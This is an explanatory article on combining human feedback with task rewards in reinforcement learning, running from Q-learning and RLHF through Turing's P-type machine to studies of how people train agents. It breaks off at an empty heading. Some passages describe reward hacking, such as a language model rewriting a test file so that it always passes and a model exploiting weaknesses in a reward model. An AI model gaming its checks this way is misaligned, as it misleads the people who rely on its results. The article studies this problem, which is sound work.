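# How human feedback and reward signals combine in training reinforcement learning agents

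## What are task reward and human feedback, and why use both?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores what it does. In most applications, the reward comes from the agent's environment or from a second program that checks the result. Examples include a video game's score, a point for a robot that reaches its charger, and a pass for computer code that runs correctly. A reward that doesn't require a person to judge each case is a task reward. People can also teach the agent by approving or disapproving of what they watch it do, picking the better of two attempts, correcting a mistake, or explaining what they want. These signals are called human feedback. Some agents learn from only one of the two sources. Work on agents that learn from both goes back at least to the early 1990s and now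 extends to robots and large language models.

### The vocabulary in a small example

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent's state is the square it is on. In every state it has two possible actions, a step left or a step right, and a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns 0. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance. For example, on square 3 the agent might step right nine times in ten.

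Agents usually give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, multiplies each reward once for every earlier step, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. The direct route takes four steps and earns a reward of 1 on the fourth, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that steps back once needs six steps, so its return is 0.9⁵, about 0.590. Without the discount, both routes would have a return of 1, and the agent would gain nothing by taking the shorter one.

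The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that otherwise always goes right, a step right from square 2 is worth 0.81, while a step left is worth 0.656 because the agent then has to start again from square 1. An action's advantage is its value minus the return the agent would get on average from that state, so the step left has an advantage of about −0.154.

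The agent does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it begins with a guess for each of them and corrects the guess after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of how people's advice can enter the learning process, give the rule:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

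Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose that all the guesses start at 0, that α is 0.5 and that the agent happens to take the direct route each time. The first arrival raises the value of stepping right from square 4 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The second gives stepping right from square 3 a value of 0.225, and the third gives stepping right from square 2 a value of about 0.101. Stepping right from square 1 looks better than stepping left only after the fourth arrival, whereas a person watching could have said "good" after the first step.

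With only five squares, this is a small nuisance, but in larger problems it can stop learning altogether. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as its running example. Points in the game are so rare that an agent exploring at random may hardly ever score one.

### Kinds of human feedback

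Najar and Chetouani classify teaching signals by what the teacher has to do and by whether the signal concerns a past or future action. These distinctions apply to the corridor as follows.

| Kind of feedback | In the corridor | What the agent can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | "Good", after a step right from square 2 | How good that action was | What else would have been good, or better |
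| Comparison | A person sees a four-step run and a six-step run and prefers the shorter | Which of two pieces of behaviour is better | By how much, and because of which step |
| Correction | "No, right", after a step left | That the action was wrong, and which one was right | How much the mistake mattered |
| Instruction | "Go right", before the step | What to do now | Whether the same holds on other squares |
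| Demonstration | A person steers the agent to square 5 | A whole run of suitable actions | What to do on squares the person never visited |

Approval and comparison are both evaluative feedback, since they convey only how good or bad the behaviour was. They carry less information than a correction but are easier to give, because the teacher only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who improves a professional athlete's performance without being able to match it. Similarly, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

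This convenience has narrowed research on human feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and found so much reliance on pairwise comparison that many researchers treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as the same thing. They consider comparison a very limited way to communicate. For example, someone setting up a household robot would want to show it where the plates go or comment on what it just did. Choosing between two recordings would convey this less directly.

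### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison is not a number, and a reinforcement learning agent needs one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

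Liu and colleagues give an example in which two language models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person judging the answers preferred it. Suppose a model being trained scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the person had chosen the Zuma answer, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. After many thousands of such corrections, the result is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a piece of behaviour and can then serve as a reward. For text, developers usually build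 it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single score.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the difference between two answers' scores from the proportion of people who prefer each. If 80 people in 100 prefer A to B, A's score must be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, A's score is 2.77 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 94 people in 100 will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. This prediction depends on the assumption that everyone's judgements fit on a single scale. If half the people like short answers and half like long ones, the fitted difference is zero, just as it would be if no one cared about length. The judgements also have known weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators may disagree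 and that some reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that developers test a reward model on comparisons not used in its training, and on the behaviour it leads to, rather than treat its raw score as a measure of worth.

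Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure built around such a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models, divides it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. The terms from the corridor example still apply, with some changes. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is usually one action, so an episode lasts one step and there is nothing to discount. In the final stage, developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving its answers.

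Language models can learn from task rewards too. A program can compare the final line of a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a set of tests on code the model writes. Training on checkable rewards like these is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Poor yet flawless, rich yet flawed

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) makes the classic case for using both signals. It calls the task reward "poor yet flawless" and human feedback rich in information yet flawed.

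Task reward can tell an agent little about individual moves. If a chess program's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, a brilliant opening move and a blunder both get 0, and the agent has to work out much later which was which. A person watching the game already has some idea of where a move leads, so their feedback takes long-term consequences into account. They can mark the blunder as bad within seconds, as soon as they form an opinion and press a button. But people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards, so their feedback will be imperfect too.

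Knox and Stone's earlier results were consistent with this. Their previous system, TAMER, learned to predict a trainer's approval and chose the action it predicted the trainer would like best, without using task reward. In Tetris and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents trained by people performed much better in the early sessions, but many of the agents that learned from task reward later overtook them. It was natural to hope that one agent could have both the fast start and the better final performance, and the 2010 paper tested eight ways of combining the two signals to achieve this.

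Knox and Stone meant "flawless" as a matter of definition. Within the formal problem, the reward and the rules for moving between states determine which policies are optimal, so a policy with the highest possible return cannot be wrong. In chess, a reward for winning is also flawless in the ordinary sense, because the players want to win. For most other tasks, a person had to write the reward, and it may still not describe what that person wanted. Knox and Stone argued for adding the task reward only when the goal behaviour is agreed beforehand.

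Even in the corridor, a small omission can make the reward differ from what the owner wants. Suppose the owner wants the agent to carry a parcel from square 1 to square 5, but a sensor on square 5 gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters, with or without the parcel. Picking up the parcel takes one extra step, so an agent that delivers it gets a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.656, while an agent that leaves it behind gets 0.729. The best policy under this reward is to arrive without the parcel, and more training on the same reward won't correct that.

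The sensor gives a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want and may differ from it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to compression, in which a single score has to represent many qualities, so quite different behaviours end up with the same value. In its example, a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. In the corridor, the sensor registers an arrival with the parcel and one without it as the same event.

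Some checkable rewards are easier to hack than others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed in which a language model solves arithmetic puzzles and can also write to the file that contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. The paper counts an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which can happen if the model rewrites the test so that it always passes. For ordinary mathematics problems scored by their final answer, the paper considers the two rewards nearly the same. That seems fair when people want only the answer, but when they also want sound reasoning, checking the final answer doesn't test for it.

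Definitions of reward hacking differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. For example, if a model tampers with one test in ten but honestly solves far more puzzles than it did before training, it is hacking by the measure in *Countdown-Code* but may be an improvement by Laidlaw's standard.

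A reward model is also a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists learned preferences and hand-written objectives as the two sources of proxy rewards. When neither signal is flawless, the argument for using both depends on their failing in different places. The sensor keeps measuring when the owner's attention lapses, but the owner can see that the parcel is still on square 1.

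### Two roles for feedback, and where it can enter

Human feedback can guide an agent toward a goal already set by the task reward, or it can define the goal, in which case any task reward is only a hint. Zhang and colleagues describe human guidance both as a way to specify a task and as a supplement that speeds up learning where a reward exists. Metz and colleagues associate RLHF with environments that offer no reward function, and add that some tasks, such as those judged on aesthetic grounds, may have no true reward function to recover.

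The role of feedback affects how an agent should be designed and evaluated. When the task reward sets the goal, a designer wants the influence of feedback to fade, so that a trainer's errors do not persist in the finished policy. Knox and Stone made this a condition on their methods. When feedback defines the goal, fading it out would remove the goal. The corridor agent would learn to carry the parcel while its owner was complaining, then stop once the feedback faded. Return under the task reward is the right measure of success when feedback only guides the agent, but it can be quite misleading when feedback defines the goal.

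Feedback can also take effect at different points in the learning process. Najar and Chetouani distinguish between the reward, the action values, the policy and the decision itself. If the owner approves of a step right from square 2, that approval could act at any of these points.

If the approval is used as reward, the program converts it into a number, Rʰ, and adds it to the task reward R, giving R′ = R + Rʰ. This is a form of reward shaping. The agent then treats approval like any other reward, and credit spreads back to the step from square 1 that made the approved step possible. Adding the two rewards carelessly can also change which route is best. RLHF also uses human feedback as reward, but in its basic form the reward model's score replaces the task reward instead of adding to it.

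Approval can instead adjust the action value directly. The reasoning is that a person who says "good" has already considered where the action leads, so the approval describes its long-run worth and the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti did this in 1994 by setting the discount factor for this feedback to zero.

When feedback is applied to the choice of action, it influences what the agent does next without directly changing the values it has learned. For instance, the agent might take the owner's preferred action some of the time, then learn from the task reward how that action turned out. Bad advice wastes attempts, but the agent can still learn that the advice was bad if the task reward is correct.

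Feedback can also guide the policy update. Many algorithms store adjustable action probabilities and raise the probability of an action that turned out better than expected. Human approval can replace the algorithm's estimate of how much better than expected the action was, or add to it, so saying "good" after the agent steps right from square 2 makes that step more likely next time. Policy shaping usually means changing action probabilities through feedback without changing the reward. Najar and Chetouani use a separate term, decision biasing, for advice that affects only the current action.

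At most of these points, the designer can either use each of the teacher's signals as it arrives or first fit a model of the teacher and use its predictions instead. An owner who has said "good" twenty times has judged only a few situations. A fitted model extends those judgements to every step the agent takes, including steps the owner might have judged differently.

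## What did Turing say about teaching a machine, and what came of it?

The British mathematician Alan Turing designed a machine that learns from reward and punishment in 1948, before he had a computer to run it on. His design also gave the teacher a second way to communicate with the machine. Turing described the machine in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he was helping to design an electronic computer. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) reprints the report alongside his better-known 1950 article, which makes the general case for educating a machine instead of programming everything it needs to know.

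### The P-type machine

Turing thought that an infant's cortex is largely unorganised and that training organises it. A child's training seemed to him to depend largely on rewards and punishments, so he wanted to know whether two inputs, "pleasure" and "pain", would be enough to organise a machine. He tried this with a design he called a P-type machine.

A P-type machine is always in one of a fixed number of situations. For each situation, a table gives a fixed visible action and a way of choosing between two possible next situations, called alternatives 0 and 1. In some situations this choice starts out blank, and the machine learns only by filling in these blanks. When it reaches a blank, it picks 0 or 1 at random, enters the choice in the table as tentative and acts on it. It repeats that choice whenever it returns to the same situation. A pain signal erases every tentative entry, and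 a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

In other situations the choice depends on a memory unit, which is a switch inside the machine, or on a sense line, which is an input that the teacher sets to 0 or 1. Turing wrote that the sense lines let the teacher communicate "unemotionally", meaning through signals other than pleasure and pain. Proudfoot (2014) argues in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that Turing used these words tongue-in-cheek and that "cancellation instruction" would describe a pain signal just as well.

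Turing's worked example has five situations:

| Situation | Visible action | What decides the next situation | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Learned entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B (also sets the memory to 1) | Learned entry | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | Learned entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A (also sets the memory to 0) | Sense line | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | Memory unit | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns come from doubling the situation's number, adding 1 for alternative 1, and taking the remainder after dividing by 5, with a remainder of 0 counted as situation 5.

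In the sample run that Copeland reprints, the machine starts in situation 3. It draws a 0, enters it and goes to situation 1, where it draws a 1 and goes back to 3. With both entries filled, it alternates between the two situations, and an observer sees the actions B, A, B, A. After seven choices the teacher sends a pain signal, which erases both entries. The machine, now in situation 1, draws a 0 this time, so it moves to situation 2 and then to 4, where the sense line controls what it does next. While the teacher holds the line at 1, the machine stays there and repeats action A. When the teacher switches the line to 0, it moves to situation 3.

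The pain signal broke the cycle but didn't indicate what was wrong or what to do instead. Escape depended on the new random draws, because if the next two had matched the original ones, a one-in-four chance, the machine would have gone back to alternating B and A. The sense line gave the teacher exact control, but only in situation 4, and only because Turing had built that response into the table as one that rewards and punishments couldn't change.

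The learning rule has two further weaknesses. Each signal settles all the tentative entries at once, so the machine treats every choice since the last signal alike, whether or not it helped. The rule also never reopens a permanent entry, so a single mistimed pleasure signal can make a mistake permanent. Q-learning avoids this by correcting its estimates a little at a time, so later experience can undo an early error. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, see such small adjustments as the key to successful training methods, and they think Turing never considered them.

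### Why his own training procedure disappointed him

Turing had to run the P-type machine by hand on paper, and he suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. He wanted to train it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. This looked difficult with only a few scattered memory units, so he added a large external memory and then succeeded.

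Turing began by applying pain continuously while he varied some of the sense lines. Under constant pain no tentative entry survives, so the machine kept choosing at random. After watching its visible actions for thousands of moments, he could identify which situation it was in. He then punished it less and worked out which situations depended on the sense lines and the memory units. Once he had reconstructed the whole table, he decided which entries would turn the machine into a universal one.

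He started teaching only after that, letting the machine wander from situation to situation while he rewarded the choices that matched his plan and punished those that didn't. He also recommended punishing irrelevant choices, because the machine might otherwise get stuck in a ring of situations that had nothing to do with the task.

Turing called this technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way a child learns. Unlike a schoolteacher, who can teach without a complete map of a pupil's brain, Turing needed a complete map of the machine before he could teach it. He had already solved the problem himself by the time he began to reward the machine, so the rewards and punishments were a slow way of copying his solution into the table.

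Turing wanted to try methods closer to ordinary education but found the work too laborious by hand. He suggested that once electronic computers were available, a programmer could simulate the machine along with a fixed "teaching policy", let the two run together for a while, and then check on progress like an "inspector of schools". Under such a policy, a program would compute the rewards and punishments. The 1948 report therefore considers both a human teacher and an automatic one, but as alternatives.

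### The child machine of 1950

Turing (1950) returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in written conversation. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wanted a faster method than writing the program by hand, because he produced about a thousand digits a day, and sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years if none of their work was thrown away.

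Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and other experience. A programmer could try to reproduce the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and therefore fairly easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to work, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

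Turing proposed to teach the machine with rewards and punishments, which he now defined more generally than in 1948. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to be repeated, while a reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to be repeated. He added that these definitions don't presuppose that the machine has feelings. They are closer to modern reinforcement learning than the P-type rule is, because they concern probabilities, whereas under the P-type rule a single signal erases an entry or makes it permanent. Turing also said he had taught one child machine "a few things", but by too unorthodox a method for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he was probably referring to the P-type experiments.

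Turing expected a teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. His own 1948 procedure had required the teacher to know what was going on inside. According to Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, he even wanted the project to forbid the teacher any detailed knowledge of how the machine worked. This makes the lessons more like a child's, but such a teacher can't tell whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound, and neither can an automatic check of the final answer.

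Turing left the third ingredient, experience other than education, largely unexplained. A task reward would fit there, and he came close to this idea when he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)". He discussed random and systematic search using the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Simple arithmetic confirms the answer, 81, so this search needs no teacher. Turing did propose combining reward with instruction, but he never proposed that a machine should learn from a teacher's rewards and a computed score together.

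### How much can rewards teach?

Turing wrote that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions about the text, and who received a blow for every "no", would be "very sore indeed" by the end, he wrote.

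A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among 26 equally likely letters takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a text of 1,000 such letters takes about 4,700 signals at best, when every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. A child who guesses each letter in turn, without repeating a wrong guess, needs 13.5 guesses per letter on average, or about 13,500 signals for the whole text. If the child had to recite all 1,000 letters before hearing "yes" or "no", there would be 26¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts to try.

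Several things can lower the number of signals needed. Letters in a real poem are not equally likely, and if the child's knowledge of English narrowed each one down to four equally likely candidates, 2,000 signals would be enough. A score from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.6 bits, provided the teacher can use all 100 levels reliably. If the teacher can reward, punish or do nothing at each moment, doing nothing also conveys information, and each moment can carry up to 1.58 bits. Turing's bound therefore holds only "roughly speaking", as he wrote.

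The bound also applies to a computed reward. A pass or fail from an automatic test carries at most one bit, as does a person's choice between two answers. Together they provide at most two bits per attempt. If the person always agrees with the test, the person's choice adds no information.

### Orders and the unemotional channel

Turing's remedy was to use rewards to teach the machine a language. Once it had learned to obey orders in, say, a symbolic language, the teacher could send further orders through the unemotional channels and would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

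The poem shows how large the saving could be. Suppose the teacher can send 26 different code signals, one for each letter, but the pupil doesn't know which signal stands for which letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to match signals to letters. Finding the right one takes about 88.4 bits, so in the best case 89 rewards and punishments would be enough. After that, the teacher could dictate all 1,000 letters of the poem, and then any other text, through the code signals alone. This estimate is generous to Turing because it assumes the pupil already understands that each signal stands for a letter and that it should write that letter down. The teacher might have to use rewards to teach this as well.

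Turing also considered building more into the machine from the start, such as a complete system of logical inference and a store of statements it treats as established. If one of these is "Everything that teacher says is true" and the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine can infer that it should do its homework, and it is built to begin once it has drawn that conclusion. This step involves no reward. The machine would act on a mistaken order just as promptly unless another rule prevented it.

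Turing had another reason to expect the need for punishment to fall. In a later passage that Proudfoot quotes, he predicted that the machine would come to recognise conditions that had often accompanied pleasure or pain. A schoolmaster's angry expression might then be enough of a warning that the cane was no longer needed.

### What followed

Proudfoot documents Turing's influence on several early researchers. Anthony Oettinger, who wrote the earliest working AI programs that could learn, described his "shopping programme" as a child machine. It ran in 1951 on EDSAC, an early computer at the University of Cambridge, and simulated a small child sent out to buy things. The program remembered what each shop stocked, so it could go directly to the right shop the next time it needed an item. It learned from what it found in the shops, without a teacher's approval or a computed score.

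Also in 1951, Christopher Strachey, who wrote an early draughts program, called Turing's comparison with teaching a child "absolutely fundamental". He thought a machine should first learn with a teacher's help and later learn from experience on its own. He said he had only "the glimmerings of an idea" of how to achieve the second step.

Donald Michie had discussed the child machine with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and he said the idea led him to work on machine intelligence. In the early 1960s he built MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each matchbox stood for a position in the game, and each colour for a possible move. An operator drew a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After the game, the operator added beads of the colours played if MENACE had done well and took some away if it had lost,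 which changed the chance of making the same moves again. A person handled the beads, but MENACE learned from a task reward determined by the result of the game.

The 1948 report had much less influence. Copeland and Proudfoot recount that it was first printed in 1968 and attracted little discussion even then. Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, describes the P-type design as largely unused for more than fifty years and reports several attempts to build it in software and hardware. In one, simulated mice had to find food by smell, and a program rewarded them with pleasure when a need such as hunger was reduced. Of 255 mice with P-type controllers, most failed to learn how to survive, but three did so well by staying near the food and not exploring that the experimenter eventually had to stop them. With only three such successes, the method doesn't look reliable,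 and the mice also had a library of ready-made behaviours that Turing's design lacked. Rouly considers the P-type machine's similarity to reinforcement learning only qualitative.

Other systems resemble Turing's proposals, but that doesn't show their designers got the idea from him. In *Punish/Reward* (1973), Bernard Widrow, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra distinguished between a teacher, who supplies the right answer, and a critic, who indicates only success or failure. Their program learned to play blackjack from wins and losses, so its critic was a computed reward. Robot shaping in the 1990s borrowed the idea of a trainer from animal psychology, but the trainer was often a program. Dorigo and Colombetti, for example, wrote one that monitored their robots and rewarded each step toward the behaviour they wanted.

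*A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), by Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff, combined the two sources. A person watched the learner and occasionally told it which action to take, while it continued to learn from the task's reward. Turing had similarly paired rewards with an unemotional channel, but in his proposal the rewards came from the teacher.

Cobot, like the later TAMER, learned from people alone. Charles Isbell, Christian Shelton and colleagues described it in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2001). Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online community where people conversed and acted by typing, and it learned when to do things such as start a conversation or introduce two users to each other. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 12 each. If each signal carried one bit, the average user gave Cobot less information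 than it takes to specify three random letters. For some users, it learned clear preferences. The average reward it received fell during training, but the researchers attributed this to the habits of the people giving it, not to worse behaviour by Cobot.

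## What do people mean when they reward or punish an agent?

An agent that learns from people has to turn each "good" into a number, but the person who says it rarely thinks about how the agent should use that number. Task reward doesn't have this problem, because the agent's goal is by definition to maximise it, and the same result earns the same number on the first attempt and on the thousandth. In the corridor, an owner who says "good" after the agent steps right from square 2 might mean that the step deserves a bonus, that it leads somewhere worthwhile, that it was the correct choice, or that it was better than what the agent usually does there. Each meaning calls for a different calculation, so the designer has to assume one of them.

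### Four readings of one "good"

Suppose the program records the owner's "good" as +1. If the program sums this as a reward, the step from square 1 also gains 0.9 in discounted credit. Cobot treated its users' feedback as reward.

If the +1 is an action value, no credit passes back to earlier actions. TAMER, Knox and Stone's system for predicting a trainer's approval, works this way. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) call TAMER's signal a reward in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, while Zhang and colleagues call it a value in their 2021 survey. The two are equal for an agent that ignores everything after the current step.

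If "good" is a label, it is evidence that stepping to the right is correct. Suppose the owner judges correctly eight times in ten and the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the step is correct. One "good" raises that probability to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. The policy-shaping method Advise uses this calculation.

If "good" expresses an advantage, the size of that advantage depends on what the agent already does. Suppose the agent always steps right from every square except square 2. If it steps right from square 2 one time in ten, that step has an advantage of 0.51. The advantage falls to 0.13 when it steps right half the time and to 0.017 when it does so nine times in ten. Once the agent always steps right, the advantage is zero, even though the step is just as useful.

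| Reading | What the +1 changes | What happens when the owner stops praising the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The value of the step and of the steps that led to it | The value falls, because each unpraised repetition counts as 0 |
| Action value | The value of that step alone | Nothing if the program ignores silence, but weaker praise lowers the value |
| Label | The probability that the step is correct | Nothing if the program ignores silence |
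| Advantage | The probability of taking the step | Nothing, because a signal of 0 causes no update |

Zhang and colleagues report that in tests with simulated feedback, whether such algorithms settled on a policy depended critically on whether the feedback matched the meaning the algorithm assumed. Researchers have therefore studied what people actually do when they train an agent.

### Sophie's Kitchen

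In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie used Q-learning, with rewards from both the program and the player. The program gave −0.04 for each state short of the goal and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven, and the player could give any reward from −1 to 1 by dragging a coloured bar. Players couldn't give the robot orders, and they were paid $5 to $10 depending on how much of the task it could finish alone.

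Most players gave more rewards than punishments, even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still far from baking a cake. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and a few said they thought it would learn better from praise. Punishment may also have seemed useless because, in Q-learning, a punished action becomes less likely only when the agent returns to the same situation, so the player sees no immediate reaction.

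Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described this as feedback, but many players used it to point to what the robot should pick up next. The clearest cases were rewards for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, since leaving it there wasn't a step in baking the cake. All but three players gave such a reward at least once. The learning program didn't use the choice of object and applied every reward to the robot's last action. If the robot had just put down the spoon when the player rewarded the bowl, it learned that putting down the spoon was good.

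Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving guidance its own channel, much as Turing had proposed a separate line for orders. The player could now right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and the robot chose at random among the actions involving that object. Rewards still updated the action values. The robot also looked at the objects it was considering before it acted, so that the player could see when it was uncertain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) reported that guidance significantly improved several measures of learning in a second user study.

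### Rewards as comments

One way people communicate with rewards is by pointing to future actions. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people also communicate when they judge past actions. Someone commenting on individual actions may praise every correct one, which can let an agent that sums rewards earn more by going in circles than by finishing. The test relies on this because someone designing incentives for such an agent should avoid letting it earn more that way.

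In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path through a garden of nine tiles to a house. Each of the 24 trials showed a different dog making a single move, and the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Afterwards, the researchers asked which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile overall. According to their answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one circle of moves that brought the dog back to its starting tile with a net reward. When each response was scored from −1 to 1, the longest circle, six moves through the path and the garden, had an average total of +1.20.

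Because each trial showed a different dog, participants never saw a dog exploit their rewards. Ho and colleagues addressed this in later experiments, in which people taught a single dog that improved over time or trained actual learning algorithms. They report the same strong bias toward communication throughout. They also repeated the first experiment with two groups of 40 people. One group used a scale of physical treatment, and the other used a scale of spoken praise and scolding. At least 35 people in each group created a profitable circle, so the result doesn't seem to depend on whether the feedback is physical or spoken.

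However, only some of these people used feedback to label actions as right or wrong. In the first experiment, 15 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to where the dog ended up, and rewarded a move onto a path tile even when the dog was walking away from the house. In the corridor, a trainer like this would say "good" after a step left from square 3 because square 2 is on the route, and an agent that treated "good" as a label for the right action would learn to walk the wrong way.

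People who receive feedback may also interpret it as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. An agent that only maximises reward does not interpret feedback this way, so its designer has to supply the interpretation.

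### What a trainer's silence means

In 2016, Robert Loftin and colleagues studied trainers who do not always give feedback. As Zhang and colleagues recount, they found that some people mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish, and some give little feedback of either kind. A person's strategy can depend on their experience of training pets and on the agent's responses.

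Silence therefore means different things from different trainers. Suppose an agent's last action is equally likely to have been right or wrong. If a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and never punishes, silence lowers the probability that the action was correct to one in six. If a trainer punishes 80% of mistakes and never praises, silence raises it to five in six. If the trainer has left the room, silence doesn't change the probability.

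Loftin's algorithm, SABL, can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment and interpret silence accordingly. Instructions can also change what a trainer means by silence. Thomas Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way its trainer expected.

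### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

All these interpretations assume that a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same while the agent learns. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by showing people the same action after different histories. Online participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square without crossing green ones. In the first two attempts, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

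| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean response to the first step of the third, from −50 to 50 |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

On average, people praised the step when it improved on the agent's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise. Both responses could occur if feedback reflects advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current policy, since the same action can be better than a poor policy and worse than a good one. A fixed reward, action value or label for the step could not produce both.

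Advantage doesn't fit the numbers exactly, though. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet these participants gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly against the shortest route they were trying to teach. The researchers had also told participants in advance how well the dog was trained, which may have encouraged them to compare its behaviour with how it had behaved before.

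### The COACH update

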